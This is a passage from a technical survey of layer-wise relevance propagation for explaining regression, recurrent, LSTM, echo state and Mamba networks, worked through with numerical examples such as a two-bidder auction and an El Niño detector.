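If the reference value is zero, $t$ can be as large as the largest activation. Every reference activation is then zero, and the explanation is the ordinary one. This is appropriate when zero is a meaningful output. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies LRP to networks that control simulated muscles. Their output runs from −1 to 1, and zero means a muscle's activation stays constant, so zero serves as the reference value.

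Each neuron in the last hidden layer now has an offset: it outputs $\rho(z_j) - \tilde a_j$, where $\rho$ is the ReLU function and $z_j$ the neuron's summed input. LRP has no rule for such a neuron, so Letzgus and colleagues replace it with three ordinary ones:

$$\rho(z_j) - \tilde a_j = \rho(z_j - \tilde a_j) + \rho(-z_j) - \rho(-z_j + \tilde a_j).$$

The identity follows from the fact that the ReLU satisfies $\rho(u) - \rho(-u) = u$ for any number $u$. The first and last terms on the right therefore add up to $z_j - \tilde a_j$, and adding $\rho(-z_j)$ gives $\rho(z_j) - \tilde a_j$. The table shows that the identity holds for the three auction neurons and for a neuron whose input lies below its reference activation.

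| Neuron | $z$ | $\tilde a$ | $\rho(z) - \tilde a$ | $\rho(z - \tilde a)$ | $\rho(-z)$ | $\rho(-z + \tilde a)$ | Right-hand side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2,000 | 1,900 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| $x_1 - x_2$ | 200 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| $x_2 - x_1$ | −200 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| Other example | 50 | 80 | −30 | 0 | 0 | 30 | −30 |

In practice, three copies replace each neuron. Their incoming weights are multiplied by 1, −1 and −1, and their outgoing weights by 1, 1 and −1. Their biases include the reference activation multiplied by −1, 0 and 1. A layer of 256 neurons becomes a layer of 768, and the new network outputs exactly $f(x) - \tilde y$. Flooding depends on the activations, so the rewritten network works for only one input and one reference value, but finding $t$ takes little computation.

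Restructuring lets LRP users choose a reference output value, much as users of Integrated Gradients choose a baseline input. Flooding then finds the activations that correspond to that value.

### What restructuring gives in the auction

The rest of the calculation uses the same rules as before and leaves biases out of the denominators. The sum neuron divides its 50 dollars in proportion to the bids, which gives 27.5 and 22.5. The difference neuron assigns its 50 dollars to the first bidder. The two active copies of the remaining neuron have relevances of 100 and −100. These cancel at the inputs because the copies have identical incoming weights. In total, the first bidder receives 77.5 dollars and the second 22.5.

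This is closer to 100 and 0 than the 59.1 and 40.9 from scaling, but the second bidder still receives more than a fifth of a gain they did nothing to produce. Flooding reduced the sum neuron's contribution from 1,000 to 50, as intended, but it also halved the contribution of the difference neuron, which alone held the answer.

A reference vector with activations of 2,000, 0 and 0 would have been better here. The sum neuron then accounts for the reference value by itself, and the difference neuron keeps its full 100 dollars, which go to the first bidder. This works only because the average bid happens to equal the seller's 1,000 dollars, and a general method cannot rely on that.

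The result also depends on the propagation rule below the rewritten layers.

| Method | First bidder | Second bidder |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LRP, 500 subtracted from each | 150 | −50 |
| Ordinary LRP, scaled to a total of 100 | 59.1 | 40.9 |
| Restructuring, alpha-beta rule ($\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$) | 77.5 | 22.5 |
| Restructuring, gamma rule with $\gamma = 2.5$ | 92.8 | 7.2 |
| Restructuring, gamma rule with $\gamma = 0$ | 302.5 | −202.5 |
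| Shapley value of the clipped function | 100 | 0 |

Letzgus and colleagues used $\gamma = 2.5$ in the lower layer for their tests. In the auction, this setting comes within 8 dollars of the intended answer. Setting $\gamma \approx 1.64$ would give exactly 100 and 0, but a user would have to know the answer already to find that value.

With LRP-0 throughout and the biases included in the denominators, restructuring does not change the relevance of the inputs. LRP-0 gives the same result as Input×Gradient, which depends only on the inputs and the slopes of the function. The rewritten network computes the old function minus a constant, so it has the same slopes. Both versions assign 1,100 to the first bidder and 0 to the second, and the biases in the rewritten network absorb the other −1,000. Restructuring therefore changes the explanation only with a rule that treats positive and negative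 contributions differently, or one that keeps biases from absorbing relevance.

### When flooding misjudges what is coarse

Flooding relies on a coarse effect being concentrated in a few strongly active neurons. A trained network may instead spread it over many weakly active ones. Suppose twenty identical neurons replace the sum neuron in the auction, each with an activation of 100 and an outgoing weight of one half. The network still computes the same price for every pair of bids, and ordinary LRP still gives 650 and 450.

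Flooding now operates on twenty activations of 100 and one of 200, so the difference neuron appears to be the coarse effect. The condition gives $t \approx 9.5$. About 95 of the 100 dollars remain on the neurons that represent the sum, and fewer than 5 remain on the difference neuron. The bidders receive 57.1 and 42.9, which is slightly worse than the result from scaling.

Letzgus and colleagues saw signs of this problem in their tests. Restructuring and retraining both came closer to the Shapley value than scaling did, but the advantage of restructuring grew in networks with only 20 hidden neurons. They suggest that a small network has to keep each large effect together, and that adding neurons gradually during training might help to separate coarse effects from fine ones. If a network is already trained, a user can at least check whether a few neurons dominate the output before trusting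 a flooded explanation.

Predictions below the reference value can cause a different problem. For example, a network might predict 100 from activations of 300 and 200 with weights of 1 and −1. Changing both activations by the same amount leaves the output at 100 until the smaller one reaches zero, after which the output can only fall. Flooding can therefore reach a reference value of 50 but not one of 150.

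Letzgus and colleagues changed the formula in such cases for their network that estimates age from photographs. Activations with negative weights fall by $t$, while those with positive weights rise by $t/4$. In the example, setting $t = 40$ changes the activations to 310 and 160, which differ by the required 150. They chose this asymmetry to reach activation patterns typical of higher ages, but did not derive the factor of one quarter.

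Related methods also involve choosing where to place a reference point. *Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures* (2025) gives users a setting between 0 and 1 that moves the reference points along fixed line segments. A similar setting for flooding would make it easier to see how much an explanation depends on $\tilde a$.

### Explaining one range of the output at a time

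Letzgus, Müller and Montavon (2024), in *XpertAI*, divide the output scale into ranges of equal width $\tau$ and assign a sub-model, which they call a range expert, to each. Let the output be positive, which one can ensure by adding a constant. With $m = 0, 1, 2, \dots$, expert $m$ outputs the part of the prediction that lies in its range:

$$z_m = \min\big(\max(y - m\tau,\ 0),\ \tau\big), \qquad y = \sum_m z_m .$$

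For a predicted price of 1,200 dollars and ranges of 500 dollars, the experts output 500, 500 and 200. These sum to 1,200, so adding the experts does not change the network's prediction.

The user then poses a question, or query, as a weighted sum of the experts:

$$q = \sum_m w_m z_m .$$

With weights of 0, 0 and 1, the explanation covers why the price is above 1,000 dollars, a difference of 200 dollars. With weights of 0, 1 and 1, it covers why the price is above 500 dollars, a difference of 700 dollars. Weights between 0 and 1 make the transition gradual.

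If an attribution method is linear, meaning that its explanation of a sum is the sum of the terms' explanations, a user can explain each expert once and combine the results for any later query. If each expert's explanation adds up to that expert's output, the query's explanation also adds up to $q$. A feature irrelevant to all the experts is also irrelevant to every query.

Methods that remove features or follow gradients need only this shifting and clipping. In the auction, with ranges of 1,000 dollars, the upper expert outputs 100 and equals the clipped function for prices up to 2,000 dollars, so its Shapley values are 100 and 0.

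Clipping the output is not enough for LRP, because relevance from the upper expert would first have to pass through the single number $y$. The original network would then divide those 100 dollars in the old proportions, and the bidders would again receive 59.1 and 40.9.

Letzgus and colleagues therefore train a sub-model for each range that works directly from the activations $a$ in the network's upper layers. Let $s_m$ be its output before clipping. The loss depends on where the true prediction lies:

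$$\ell(s_m, z_m) = \begin{cases} \max(0,\ s_m) & \text{if } z_m \le 0,\\ |s_m - z_m| & \text{if } 0 < z_m < \tau,\\ \max(0,\ \tau - s_m) & \text{if } z_m \ge \tau. \end{cases}$$

The expert for prices between 1,000 and 2,000 dollars should output 100 for a price of 1,100. For a price of 800, it can output any negative number, which clipping turns into 0. For a price of 2,300, it can output any number from 1,000 up, which clipping turns into 1,000. The earlier retraining loss left out examples outside the band, so the substitute could output anything for them. The new loss at least requires their outputs to fall on the correct side of the band.

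Letzgus and colleagues switch off randomly chosen activations during training to make the sub-models rely on the same activations as the original network. Each sub-model then has to match the original even when some of the information is missing. If it relied on an activation that is only correlated with the one the original uses, it would fail whenever just one of the two was switched off. They report that this brings the Shapley values of the sub-models close to those of the original. They also freeze the output bias, as in the earlier method.

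They advise using the simplest sub-model that fits. If the activations already separate the relevant effects, a linear model without a bias is enough. Otherwise, they recommend copying the network's top layers and training them further in small steps to keep the result close to the original. This limits changes to the upper layers, whereas full retraining can alter the whole network.

In a 2024 thesis, *XAI for understanding deep neural networks in regression*, Letzgus describes XpertAI as an extension of retraining and restructuring. In practice, XpertAI is closer to retraining when used with LRP, because it also depends on learned substitutes.

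### What the range experts bring out

Letzgus and colleagues demonstrated the method on handwritten digits. They placed images of the digits 4, 5 and 6 on a scale from 0 to 1, using an algorithm that puts similar images next to one another. Each digit occupied its own part of the scale, with its images ordered by how far the digit leaned. They then trained a convolutional network to predict an image's position on the scale.

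Each digit had its own range expert. For the 4s, at the bottom of the scale, the expert's explanations matched those of ordinary LRP, since both used a reference value of zero. For the 5s and 6s, the experts' explanations showed that strokes leaning to the right lowered the prediction, which ordinary LRP had obscured. Ordinary LRP mostly showed what distinguishes a 6 from the bottom of the scale, while the top expert's explanations showed what places one 6 above another. Integrated Gradients gave similar results.

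Another demonstration used about 1,700 Spanish red wines with ratings from thousands of testers. A small network predicted the rating from features such as price, year and acidity. In ordinary Integrated Gradients explanations of the best wines, price was by far the most important feature. With XpertAI, price was the main feature only in the lowest range, where it separated average wines from poor ones. It contributed almost nothing in the top range, which separated excellent wines from good ones.

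That ordinary explanation was a valid account of why these wines were better than the worst, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean that price distinguishes an excellent wine from a good one. Both explanations describe a network that accounts for about 70% of the variance in ratings, so neither establishes what makes people enjoy a wine.

The ranges limit which reference values can be used. With boundaries at 500, 1,000 and 1,500 dollars, no combination of the experts isolates the part of a price above 1,100. Narrower ranges give a finer choice of reference values, and in Letzgus and colleagues' tests on the digits, more experts gave better explanations. However, each expert needs enough examples in its range to learn from. Letzgus and colleagues recommend choosing the boundaries from knowledge of the subject, or placing them at output values where the pattern of the network's activations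 changes.

They also suggest ways to avoid the learned sub-models. One is to explain the top layers by removing features and use LRP only for the layers below. Another is to find an exactly equivalent network, as restructuring does, for each range.

### Outputs that one number cannot describe

Restructuring handles one output at a time, because the reference activations depend on the weights of the output neuron. A network that predicts the temperature in ten cities must therefore be restructured ten times. This is inconvenient but not a fundamental problem, since each temperature can be compared with its own reference value.

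Some outputs cannot be split up in this way. *Attribution Through the Decoder* (Bin Zaqy and Bent, 2026) examines networks that predict times of day, gaze directions and rotations. For these outputs, even the subtraction in $f(x) - \tilde y$ can give the wrong difference. One of the networks estimates the time of day from a photograph of a plant. If it predicts 00:10 and the reference value is 23:50, subtraction gives a difference of 23 hours and 40 minutes, although the two times are 20 minutes apart.

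Such networks usually output several raw coordinates, and a fixed final step, the decoder, turns them into the prediction. For a gaze direction, the decoder divides a vector by its length, so (3, 4) and (6, 8) represent the same direction. A pixel that only lengthens the vector has no effect on the prediction, but it still receives relevance if one explains each coordinate separately, with or without a reference value.

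The remedy is to include the decoder in the explanation. For a vector $z$ with direction $p = z/\lVert z \rVert$, the derivative of the decoder is

$$D\pi(z) = \frac{1}{\lVert z \rVert}\,(I - pp^\top),$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. It removes any change along $p$, which affects only the length, and keeps changes at right angles to it, which turn the vector. At (3, 4), for example, a small change in the direction (0.6, 0.8) disappears, while one in the direction (0.8, −0.6) remains.

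Applying this correction only at the end is not enough for Integrated Gradients. Bin Zaqy and Bent give the example $f(a, b) = e^b(\sin a, \cos a)$, where $a$ sets the angle and $b$ sets only the length. Along the straight path from (0, 0) to $(\pi/2, 1)$, computing Integrated Gradients for the raw coordinates and then correcting the result assigns about −2.56 to $b$. Following the angle itself along the path assigns zero to $b$.

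They also built artificial images in which one half determined the vector's direction and the other half only its length. Standard attribution placed up to 72% of its total on the half that could not affect the prediction. Bin Zaqy and Bent adapted LIME, Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM, which produces coarse heatmaps for image networks. They note that earlier work on explaining regression assumes the output is a single number, and retraining, restructuring and XpertAI all share that assumption.

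## Propagating relevance through an unrolled recurrent network

A recurrent network feeds its result back into the same block of neurons. Its diagram therefore contains a loop, while LRP needs a last layer to start from and a first layer to end at. Unrolling cuts the loop open. If $F$ is the repeated block, $x_t$ the input at step $t$ and $h_t$ the state after that step, then

$$h_t = F(h_{t-1}, x_t), \qquad h_3 = F(F(F(h_0, x_1), x_2), x_3).$$

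The expression for $h_3$ describes a feed-forward network with three layers that share the same weights but each take a separate input. Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019) point out in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* that LRP works on any network without loops, which includes an unrolled recurrent network. The unrolled network has one layer for each iteration of the run being explained, even if the input determines when the network stops.

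### Dividing relevance between the input and the previous state

Suppose, for example, that a network has a single state neuron that computes $h_t = 0.5\,h_{t-1} + x_t$ and starts from $h_0 = 0$. Inputs of 4, 2 and 3 produce states of 4, 4 and 5, and the last state is the output. LRP-0 splits the 5 in proportion to the contributions, so $x_3$ receives 3 and the previous state $h_2$ receives 2. Half of $h_2$ came from $x_2$ and half from $h_1$, so each receives 1. All of $h_1$ came from $x_1$, so $x_1$ receives that 1. The three inputs therefore receive 1, 1 and 3, which add up to the output of 5.

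The weight of 0.5 is the same at every step, but the previous state received 40% of the relevance at the third step and 50% at the second because the shares also depend on the activations. The state's relevance falls from 5 to 2 to 1 going backward through the steps, so checking conservation requires adding the relevance that the later inputs have already received. A starting state other than zero would also receive a share, which would not be attributed to any input.

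Restructuring, the method for explaining a prediction against a reference value, changes only the last two layers. It can therefore be combined with unrolling if a ReLU layer and a linear layer follow the recurrent block.

### Products in gated cells

The simple network above only adds. An LSTM also multiplies. Its memory cell $c_t$ and its output $y_t$ are

$$c_t = f_t\, c_{t-1} + i_t\, z_t, \qquad y_t = o_t \tanh(c_t).$$

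Here $z_t$ is the new content that can be added to the memory. The forget gate $f_t$, the input gate $i_t$ and the output gate $o_t$ are numbers between 0 and 1 that the cell computes from the current input and its own previous output. Each product multiplies a signal by a gate, which sets how much of the signal passes. The gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler cell, contains products of the same kind.

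The general LRP formula divides relevance in proportion to the terms of a sum, so it does not apply to products. If a gate of 0.5 multiplies a signal of 4, setting either factor to zero removes the whole result of 2. Input×Gradient would credit each factor with 2, doubling the relevance. An earlier comparison of methods on LSTMs passed ordinary gradients through the products in this way, so Arras and colleagues regard it as inconclusive for LRP.

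Four rules are used to divide the relevance $R_p$ of a product. In the table, $z_g$ is the gate's summed input before the sigmoid, and $z_s$ is the signal's summed input before the tanh. The example uses $z_g = -1$, $z_s = 2$ and $R_p = 1$.

| Rule | Gate receives | Signal receives | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to the signal | $0$ | $R_p$ | 0 and 1 |
| Proportional | $\dfrac{z_g}{z_g + z_s} R_p$ | $\dfrac{z_s}{z_g + z_s} R_p$ | −1 and 2 |
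| By absolute size | $\dfrac{\lvert z_g\rvert}{\lvert z_g\rvert + \lvert z_s\rvert} R_p$ | $\dfrac{\lvert z_s\rvert}{\lvert z_g\rvert + \lvert z_s\rvert} R_p$ | 0.33 and 0.67 |
| Equal | $0.5\,R_p$ | $0.5\,R_p$ | 0.5 and 0.5 |

All four rules conserve relevance, so conservation is no reason to prefer one of them. The proportional rule brings back the unstable division. With $z_g = -1.9$ and $z_s = 2$, the gate would receive −19 and the signal 20. The rule also treats the sums as if the cell added them. A gate with $z_g = 0$ is half open and halves the signal, yet both the proportional rule and the rule by absolute size give it no relevance. The rule by absolute size also gives most of the relevance to a gate that is almost shut, with $z_g = -5$, when the signal has $z_s = 2$.

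### Whether a gate should receive relevance

Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, proposed giving all the relevance to the signal, and this rule also did best in their group's later experiments. One argument for this rule is that designers put the gates into the LSTM to control the flow of information, not to carry it.

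Although the gates receive no relevance, Arras and colleagues argue that their effect is still accounted for, because it is already reflected in the relevance that arrives from above. Suppose a memory cell receives a signal of 0.8 at two steps, through a gate of 0.9 the first time and 0.1 the second, with no forgetting in between. It then holds 0.72 + 0.08 = 0.80. If the cell's relevance is also 0.80, the two signals receive 0.72 and 0.08, a nine-to-one ratio that is due entirely to the gates.

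This answers only half of the objection. The gate's value counts, but the inputs that set it receive no relevance for doing so. For example, in a network that reads pairs of a number and a flag and adds up the flagged numbers, a flag that acts only by opening the input gate receives zero relevance, although changing it would change the sum. Arras and colleagues ran into this problem when they designed an arithmetic test in 2019, and they left explicit flags out of the input because it was unclear how much relevance a flag should receive.

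In a trained LSTM the roles are seldom so separate, because the same input usually feeds both the gates and the signal. In the 2017 study, which explained an LSTM's ratings of film reviews, negations did receive relevance, and its sign depended on the words that followed. In explanations of the "very negative" score, "not" had negative relevance before "horrible" and positive relevance before "funny". LRP can therefore still assign relevance to a word that modifies another under this rule, but a relevance of zero is poor evidence that an input had no influence.

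Arras and colleagues added a derivation in 2019, using deep Taylor decomposition. They model the relevance of the product as

$$\hat R_p(z_g, z_s) = \mathrm{sigm}(z_g)\, \tanh(z_s)\, c_p$$

with a constant $c_p$, and look for the nearest point where it is zero. A sigmoid is never zero, so the signal has to vanish, and the nearest root point is $(z_g, 0)$. The gate's sum does not change between this point and the actual input, so its term in the expansion is zero and the signal receives everything.

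The signal's term, $\mathrm{sigm}(z_g)\, z_s\, c_p$, does not exactly match the relevance available to distribute, because it has $z_s$ in place of $\tanh(z_s)$. At $z_s = 2$ this factor is 2 instead of 0.96, so the term is about twice the available relevance. The derivation is exact only for cells that replace the tanh with a ReLU or with no function. If the signal, like the gate, passes through a sigmoid, the product has no root point and the argument fails. Arras and colleagues recognise this and suggest a different rule for such cells.

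Once the gates receive nothing, relevance takes a simple form over time. Suppose the signal depends only on the current input. The content $p_{t-k}$ that entered the memory $k$ steps before the end then has the relevance

$$R_{t-k} = \big(f_t\, f_{t-1} \cdots f_{t-k+1}\big)\; p_{t-k}\; c,$$

where $c$ is the same for all steps. With forget gates of 0.9, content from 20 steps back counts for only 12% of equal content from the last step. No relevance has gone missing here. The memory itself has faded, and the explanation reflects that.

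Choosing a suitable architecture before training can avoid much of the difficulty. Arras and colleagues describe an LSTM whose forget gate is fixed at 1 and whose signal is always positive, so that contributions cannot cancel. The signal receives only the current input, and the gates receive only the outputs of other memory cells, so the signal is the only direct route from the input. Negative biases keep the memory from drifting upwards. A simpler version has no gates. They report that these reduced networks often predict about as well as the standard LSTM, but this approach does not help with a network that is already in use.

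### An echo state network that detects El Niño

In *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation for Echo State Networks Applied to Earth System Variability*, Landt-Hayen, Claus and colleagues (2022) applied LRP over 180 steps to an echo state network, a recurrent network without gates. Its recurrent block is a "reservoir" of sparsely connected neurons with random, untrained weights. Only the output weights are fitted, by linear regression on the reservoir's final state. Their network had 300 reservoir neurons and therefore 301 trained parameters, while the ordinary network they used for comparison had 87,993.

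The reservoir was of the leaky kind. With a leak rate $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, its state follows

$$x(t) = (1-\alpha)\,x(t-1) + \alpha \tanh\!\big(W_{in}u(t) + b_{in} + W_{res}\,x(t-1) + b_{res}\big),$$

where $u(t)$ is the input. The state keeps a fraction $1-\alpha$ of its previous value and takes up new material at the rate $\alpha$, so a high leak rate means a short memory.

The inputs were monthly maps of sea surface temperature from 1880 to 2021, expressed as departures from the seasonal average. Landt-Hayen and colleagues treated longitude as time, so the network read each map from left to right, one column of 89 values at a time. It had to predict an index of temperature in part of the tropical Pacific. Values of at least 0.5 define El Niño, and values of −0.5 or less define its cold counterpart, La Niña. They left out the months in between, which gave 832 maps for training and 209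 for validation. The network is a regression network, although they used only the sign of its output to tell the two events apart. An index of zero stands for average conditions, so zero is a sensible reference value.

To explain a prediction, they unrolled the reservoir and propagated the output's relevance back through all 180 steps. At each step, some relevance goes to the current input column, and the rest returns to the previous state by two routes, directly through the retained fraction of that state and indirectly through the tanh. The leak rate controls how quickly the relevance in the state decays. On the direct route alone, 61% of a contribution remains after 50 steps at a leak rate of 0.01, 8% at 0.05 and about 0.001% at 0.2.

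Unlike the other columns, the first has no earlier state to pass relevance to, so it absorbs all the relevance that is left. With a low leak rate, this remainder was unreasonably large. Landt-Hayen and colleagues therefore put a dummy column of ones in front of every map. This column is identical for all maps, so it does not affect the network's performance. It absorbs the remaining relevance, and they leave it out of the finished map.

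This keeps the residue away from real places, but it also removes part of the total. A constant input behaves much like a bias, and no feature explains its relevance. The discarded amount hardly matters for a heatmap, but it should be reported alongside the relevances in a regression problem where people read them as degrees or dollars.

At a leak rate of 0.01 the network classified all training maps and 99% of the validation maps correctly. The relevance map, averaged over all El Niño training maps, was highest in the tropical Pacific, where the index is measured. Higher leak rates shortened the memory, and the relevance moved accordingly:

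| Leak rate | Validation accuracy | Where the relevance lies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99% | Tropical Pacific |
| 0.05 | 99% | Tropical Pacific |
| 0.2 | 95% | Mostly in the later columns |
| 0.4 | 58% | Mostly in the later columns |

The maps explain the loss of accuracy: by the time the network produces its output, it has forgotten the columns that matter.

The network reads each map from left to right, and this order could have shaped the result. To check, Landt-Hayen and colleagues shuffled the columns of all maps in the same random order and trained the network again. Its accuracy was unchanged, and the relevance map resembled the original once they put its columns back in order. This is good evidence that, at a low leak rate, a column's position in the sequence does not determine its relevance.

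The task was easy, since linear regression also reached 100%, and the maps were compared with the known region by eye. The propagation rule described in the paper keeps only positive contributions, so the maps cannot show which areas lowered the predicted index. Still, the study shows that relevance can be propagated through 180 steps and highlight the correct region.

### How the stabiliser drains relevance over many steps

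Each application of the epsilon rule loses a little relevance. This has little effect in an image classifier with 16 layers. If every layer passes on 1/1.01 of the relevance it receives, 85% reaches the input. But a recurrent network may repeat the step hundreds of times. At the same rate, about 37% is left after 100 steps and less than 1% after 500.

The relevance lost per step depends on the size of the activations as well as on $\varepsilon$. A neuron with a summed input of 1 keeps 1/1.01 of its relevance at $\varepsilon = 0.01$, and so does a neuron with a summed input of 0.1 at $\varepsilon = 0.001$. An LSTM also contains several sums per step, each with its own stabiliser.

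This loss is worse than a uniform one because earlier inputs lose more relevance. In the example with 100 steps, the last input loses 1% of its relevance and the first loses 63%. The resulting explanation looks like that of a network with a fading memory, even if the network retains its first input perfectly. Comparing the sum of all relevances with the output shows how much relevance was lost, although biases may account for some of the difference because they can absorb relevance too.

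The simplest precaution is to use as little stabiliser as possible. In their 2019 arithmetic tests, Arras and colleagues needed none. For film reviews they used a constant of 0.001, except with the proportional gate rule, which needed 0.2 for numerical stability.

Their formula from 2017 avoids the leak altogether. It hands the stabiliser's share back to the $N$ neurons below in equal parts:

$$R_{j \leftarrow k} = \frac{z_{jk} + \big(\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_k) + \delta\, b_k\big)/N}{z_k + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_k)}\; R_k .$$

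With $\delta = 1$ the neurons below also share the bias term, so the fractions add up to exactly one, while with $\delta = 0$ only the bias absorbs relevance. The earlier example had a neuron with contributions of 3 and −1, a relevance of 2 and no bias. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$ the ordinary epsilon rule gives 2.4 and −0.8, and this version gives 2.6 and −0.6, which add up to 2. However, every neuron below receives an equal part of the stabiliser's share, even if it contributed nothing. Over a long chain, that would make the explanation less specific, whereas the ordinary rule would lose relevance.

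### Relative LRP: propagation without the division

Nyiri and Gibaru (2025), in *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, remove the division that makes a stabiliser necessary. In place of a neuron's summed input, they divide by the number $M_k$ of neurons that feed it. For a fully connected layer, their rule is

$$R_j = \sum_k \frac{z_{jk}}{M_k}\, R_k .$$

No denominator can approach zero, and there is no constant to choose. Nyiri and Gibaru state that the relevances still add up to the output, apart from a factor common to all inputs.

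That is a weak form of conservation, and the rule also changes the proportions, which matter more. Under LRP-0, a neuron passes on the relevance it holds, whereas relative LRP first multiplies that relevance by the neuron's activation, so strongly active neurons gain a larger share at each layer. Suppose two inputs of 3 and 1 are copied unchanged into a hidden layer and then added. LRP-0 returns 3 and 1. Relative LRP returns shares in the ratio of 9 to 1, and each further layer of copying triples the ratio. After ten such layers it is about 177,000 to 1. A recurrent network that holds two numbers in its memory copies them in this way.

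The method also needs a correction wherever two branches of a network are added. Nyiri and Gibaru found artefacts in the maps of residual networks, which add a layer's input to a later result. They removed the artefacts by rescaling each branch before the addition, which reintroduces a division. An unrolled network combines the input and the previous state in this way at every step.

They tested the method only on image classifiers, mainly by keeping the most relevant pixels and blacking out the rest. On handwritten digits, the 5% of pixels with the largest absolute relevance were enough for an accuracy above 98%. This supports the ranking of pixels in a shallow network, but gives no reason to trust the amounts of relevance assigned to them or to use the rule over many iterations.

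### Scoring paths with the Normalized Relevance Measure

Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2026), in *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework*, keep the division but apply it so that the total stays at one throughout. They unroll the network and then move all inputs to the bottom layer. An input that enters at step 80 reaches that step through extra neurons that copy it unchanged. The prediction stays the same, but each layer now contains every possible recipient of relevance. In the small network from the start of this section, the layer that holds $h_1$ also holds copies of $x_2$ and $x_3$, and the three relevances of 1, 1 and 3 add up to the full 5.

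The basic unit is a path, which Xiong and colleagues call a walk: one neuron from every layer, from input to output. Its relevance is a product of shares,

$$R(n_0, \dots, n_L) = R(n_L) \prod_{l=1}^{L} R(n_{l-1} \mid n_l), \qquad R(n_{l-1} \mid n_l) = \frac{T_{n_{l-1}, n_l}}{\sum_{n'} T_{n', n_l}},$$

where $T$ contains the contributions under the chosen propagation rule. In the small network, the final state passes 0.4 of its relevance to $h_2$, which passes 0.5 of that to $x_2$. The path from the output to $x_2$ therefore scores 0.2, which is one fifth of the output of 5.

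The relevance of any group of neurons is the sum of the relevance of all paths that run through it. These scores follow the same laws as probabilities, except that they can be negative. An ordinary backward pass computes the sums without listing the paths, which would be infeasible for 16 neurons over 100 steps. Standard LRP is the special case that considers only the input and the output.

Xiong and colleagues use sequences of 100 steps to show why normalisation is needed. Every step shows the same symbol except step 80, which shows one of two others that determines the correct class. A recurrent network with 16 state neurons learned the task perfectly. They used an alpha-beta rule with $\alpha = 1.5$ and $\beta = 0$, whose fractions add up to 1.5 instead of 1. With normalisation, step 80 received by far the most relevance. Without it, relevance exploded in the early steps. A factor of 1.5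 per step grows to about 3,300 after 20 steps and $4 \times 10^{17}$ after 100.

The demonstration is a little unfair to ordinary LRP, because the usual constraint $\alpha - \beta = 1$ already rules out such a setting. The epsilon rule is a more realistic example of the problem. It removes a different fraction of each neuron's relevance, so rescaling the finished map cannot correct the error, and the relevance has to be normalised at every step. The new framework does this by adding the small constant to the individual contributions before dividing by their sum.

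Normalisation prevents the loss of relevance, but shares still become very large when positive and negative contributions nearly cancel. The framework requires the contributions to each neuron to have a positive sum, which allows sums just above zero. A gamma rule makes such cases rarer. For a regression network, the user also has to multiply the scores by the prediction, or by its difference from the reference value, to restore the prediction's unit.

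In a second paper, Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2026) extend the framework to LSTMs. They treat each cell as a module, define the shares inside it once, and multiply the modules together:

$$R_{\text{LSTM}} = \prod_{t=1}^{T} R_{\text{cell}}(n_{t-1} \mid n_t).$$

Inside a cell, relevance passes back in three stages, from the output to the memory, from the memory to its signals, and from there to the previous state and the current input. Each link has a coefficient of 1 if it leads to a signal and 0 if it leads to a gate, and the shares are then normalised. The gate rule is therefore the one from 2017, and the objection to it still applies. The coefficients at least make the choice explicit, and a user could set them differently.

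The LSTM is only a worked example in that paper. The experiments use networks that follow contacts between people or organisations over time and update their memory with GRU cells. One network learned to predict who would be infected in a simulated epidemic among 500 people. The researchers checked whether the contacts with the highest relevance formed a chain from an initial case to the person in question. On this measure their method scored 0.84, compared with 0.35 for removing contacts one at a time and 0.13 for Input×Gradient.

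In one case, scoring contacts individually made one link of a three-link infection chain count as evidence against infection. When the researchers instead scored sets of three contacts by the paths running through all of them, the true chain ranked first.

### State-space models

Mamba belongs to the family of state-space models. For long sequences, it is an alternative to the Transformer, the design behind most large language models. Mamba's core is a recurrence without a tanh:

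$$h_t = A_t\, h_{t-1} + B_t\, x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t\, h_t .$$

If the matrices were fixed, the network would be linear, and LRP would divide each state between $h_{t-1}$ and $x_t$ as in the small example above. But Mamba computes the matrices from the input, which lets it select what to keep, so $B_t x_t$ is a product of two quantities that both depend on $x_t$. If $B_t$ were equal to $x_t$, the term would be $x_t^2$, and Input×Gradient would assign $2x_t^2$ to the input, twice the correct total.

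In *MambaLRP* (2024), Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues used conservation to find the components that cause such errors, and wrote new propagation rules for them. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026), a study of image models, lists these components as the input-dependent recurrence, a gate that multiplies its output, and the SiLU activation function.

SiLU multiplies a number by its own sigmoid, so the number acts as both gate and signal. For an input of 2, the output is 1.76, but Input×Gradient gives 2.18. If we treat the sigmoid as a constant, Input×Gradient also gives 1.76. Likewise, if we hold the recurrence's matrices constant at their forward-pass values, the recurrence is linear, relevance passes only through the signal, and the relevances of all inputs add up to the output.

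Rezaei Jafari and colleagues report better explanations than earlier methods across a range of models and datasets, and they used their method to examine how far back in the input Mamba models draw information. But holding the matrices fixed is a form of the LSTM's gate rule, and like that rule, it misses the influence an input has by causing the network to keep or discard something else. This kind of selection distinguishes Mamba from a plain linear recurrence.

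## Networks whose number of iterations varies

The depth of an unrolled network changes with the number of iterations. This causes little trouble for an LSTM that reads film reviews, because an 80-word review takes 80 iterations and each iteration reads a new word. Other networks apply their block repeatedly to the same input. Their output can depend on the number of iterations, and some compute that number from the input. LRP can explain any single run of such a network. However, explanations of runs with different numbers of iterations are hard to compare, and they don't show why the network stopped when it did.

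### What sets the count

When the length of the input sequence determines the number of iterations, the content of the input does not affect that number. For example, two 80-word reviews produce the same unrolled network with different activations. This case also includes the echo state network that processed its maps column by column.

With many looped transformers, the user sets the count. Le, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *Looped Transformers*, define the basic design as

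$$h_0 = P(x), \qquad h_{n+1} = F(h_n), \qquad \hat y = G(h_N),$$

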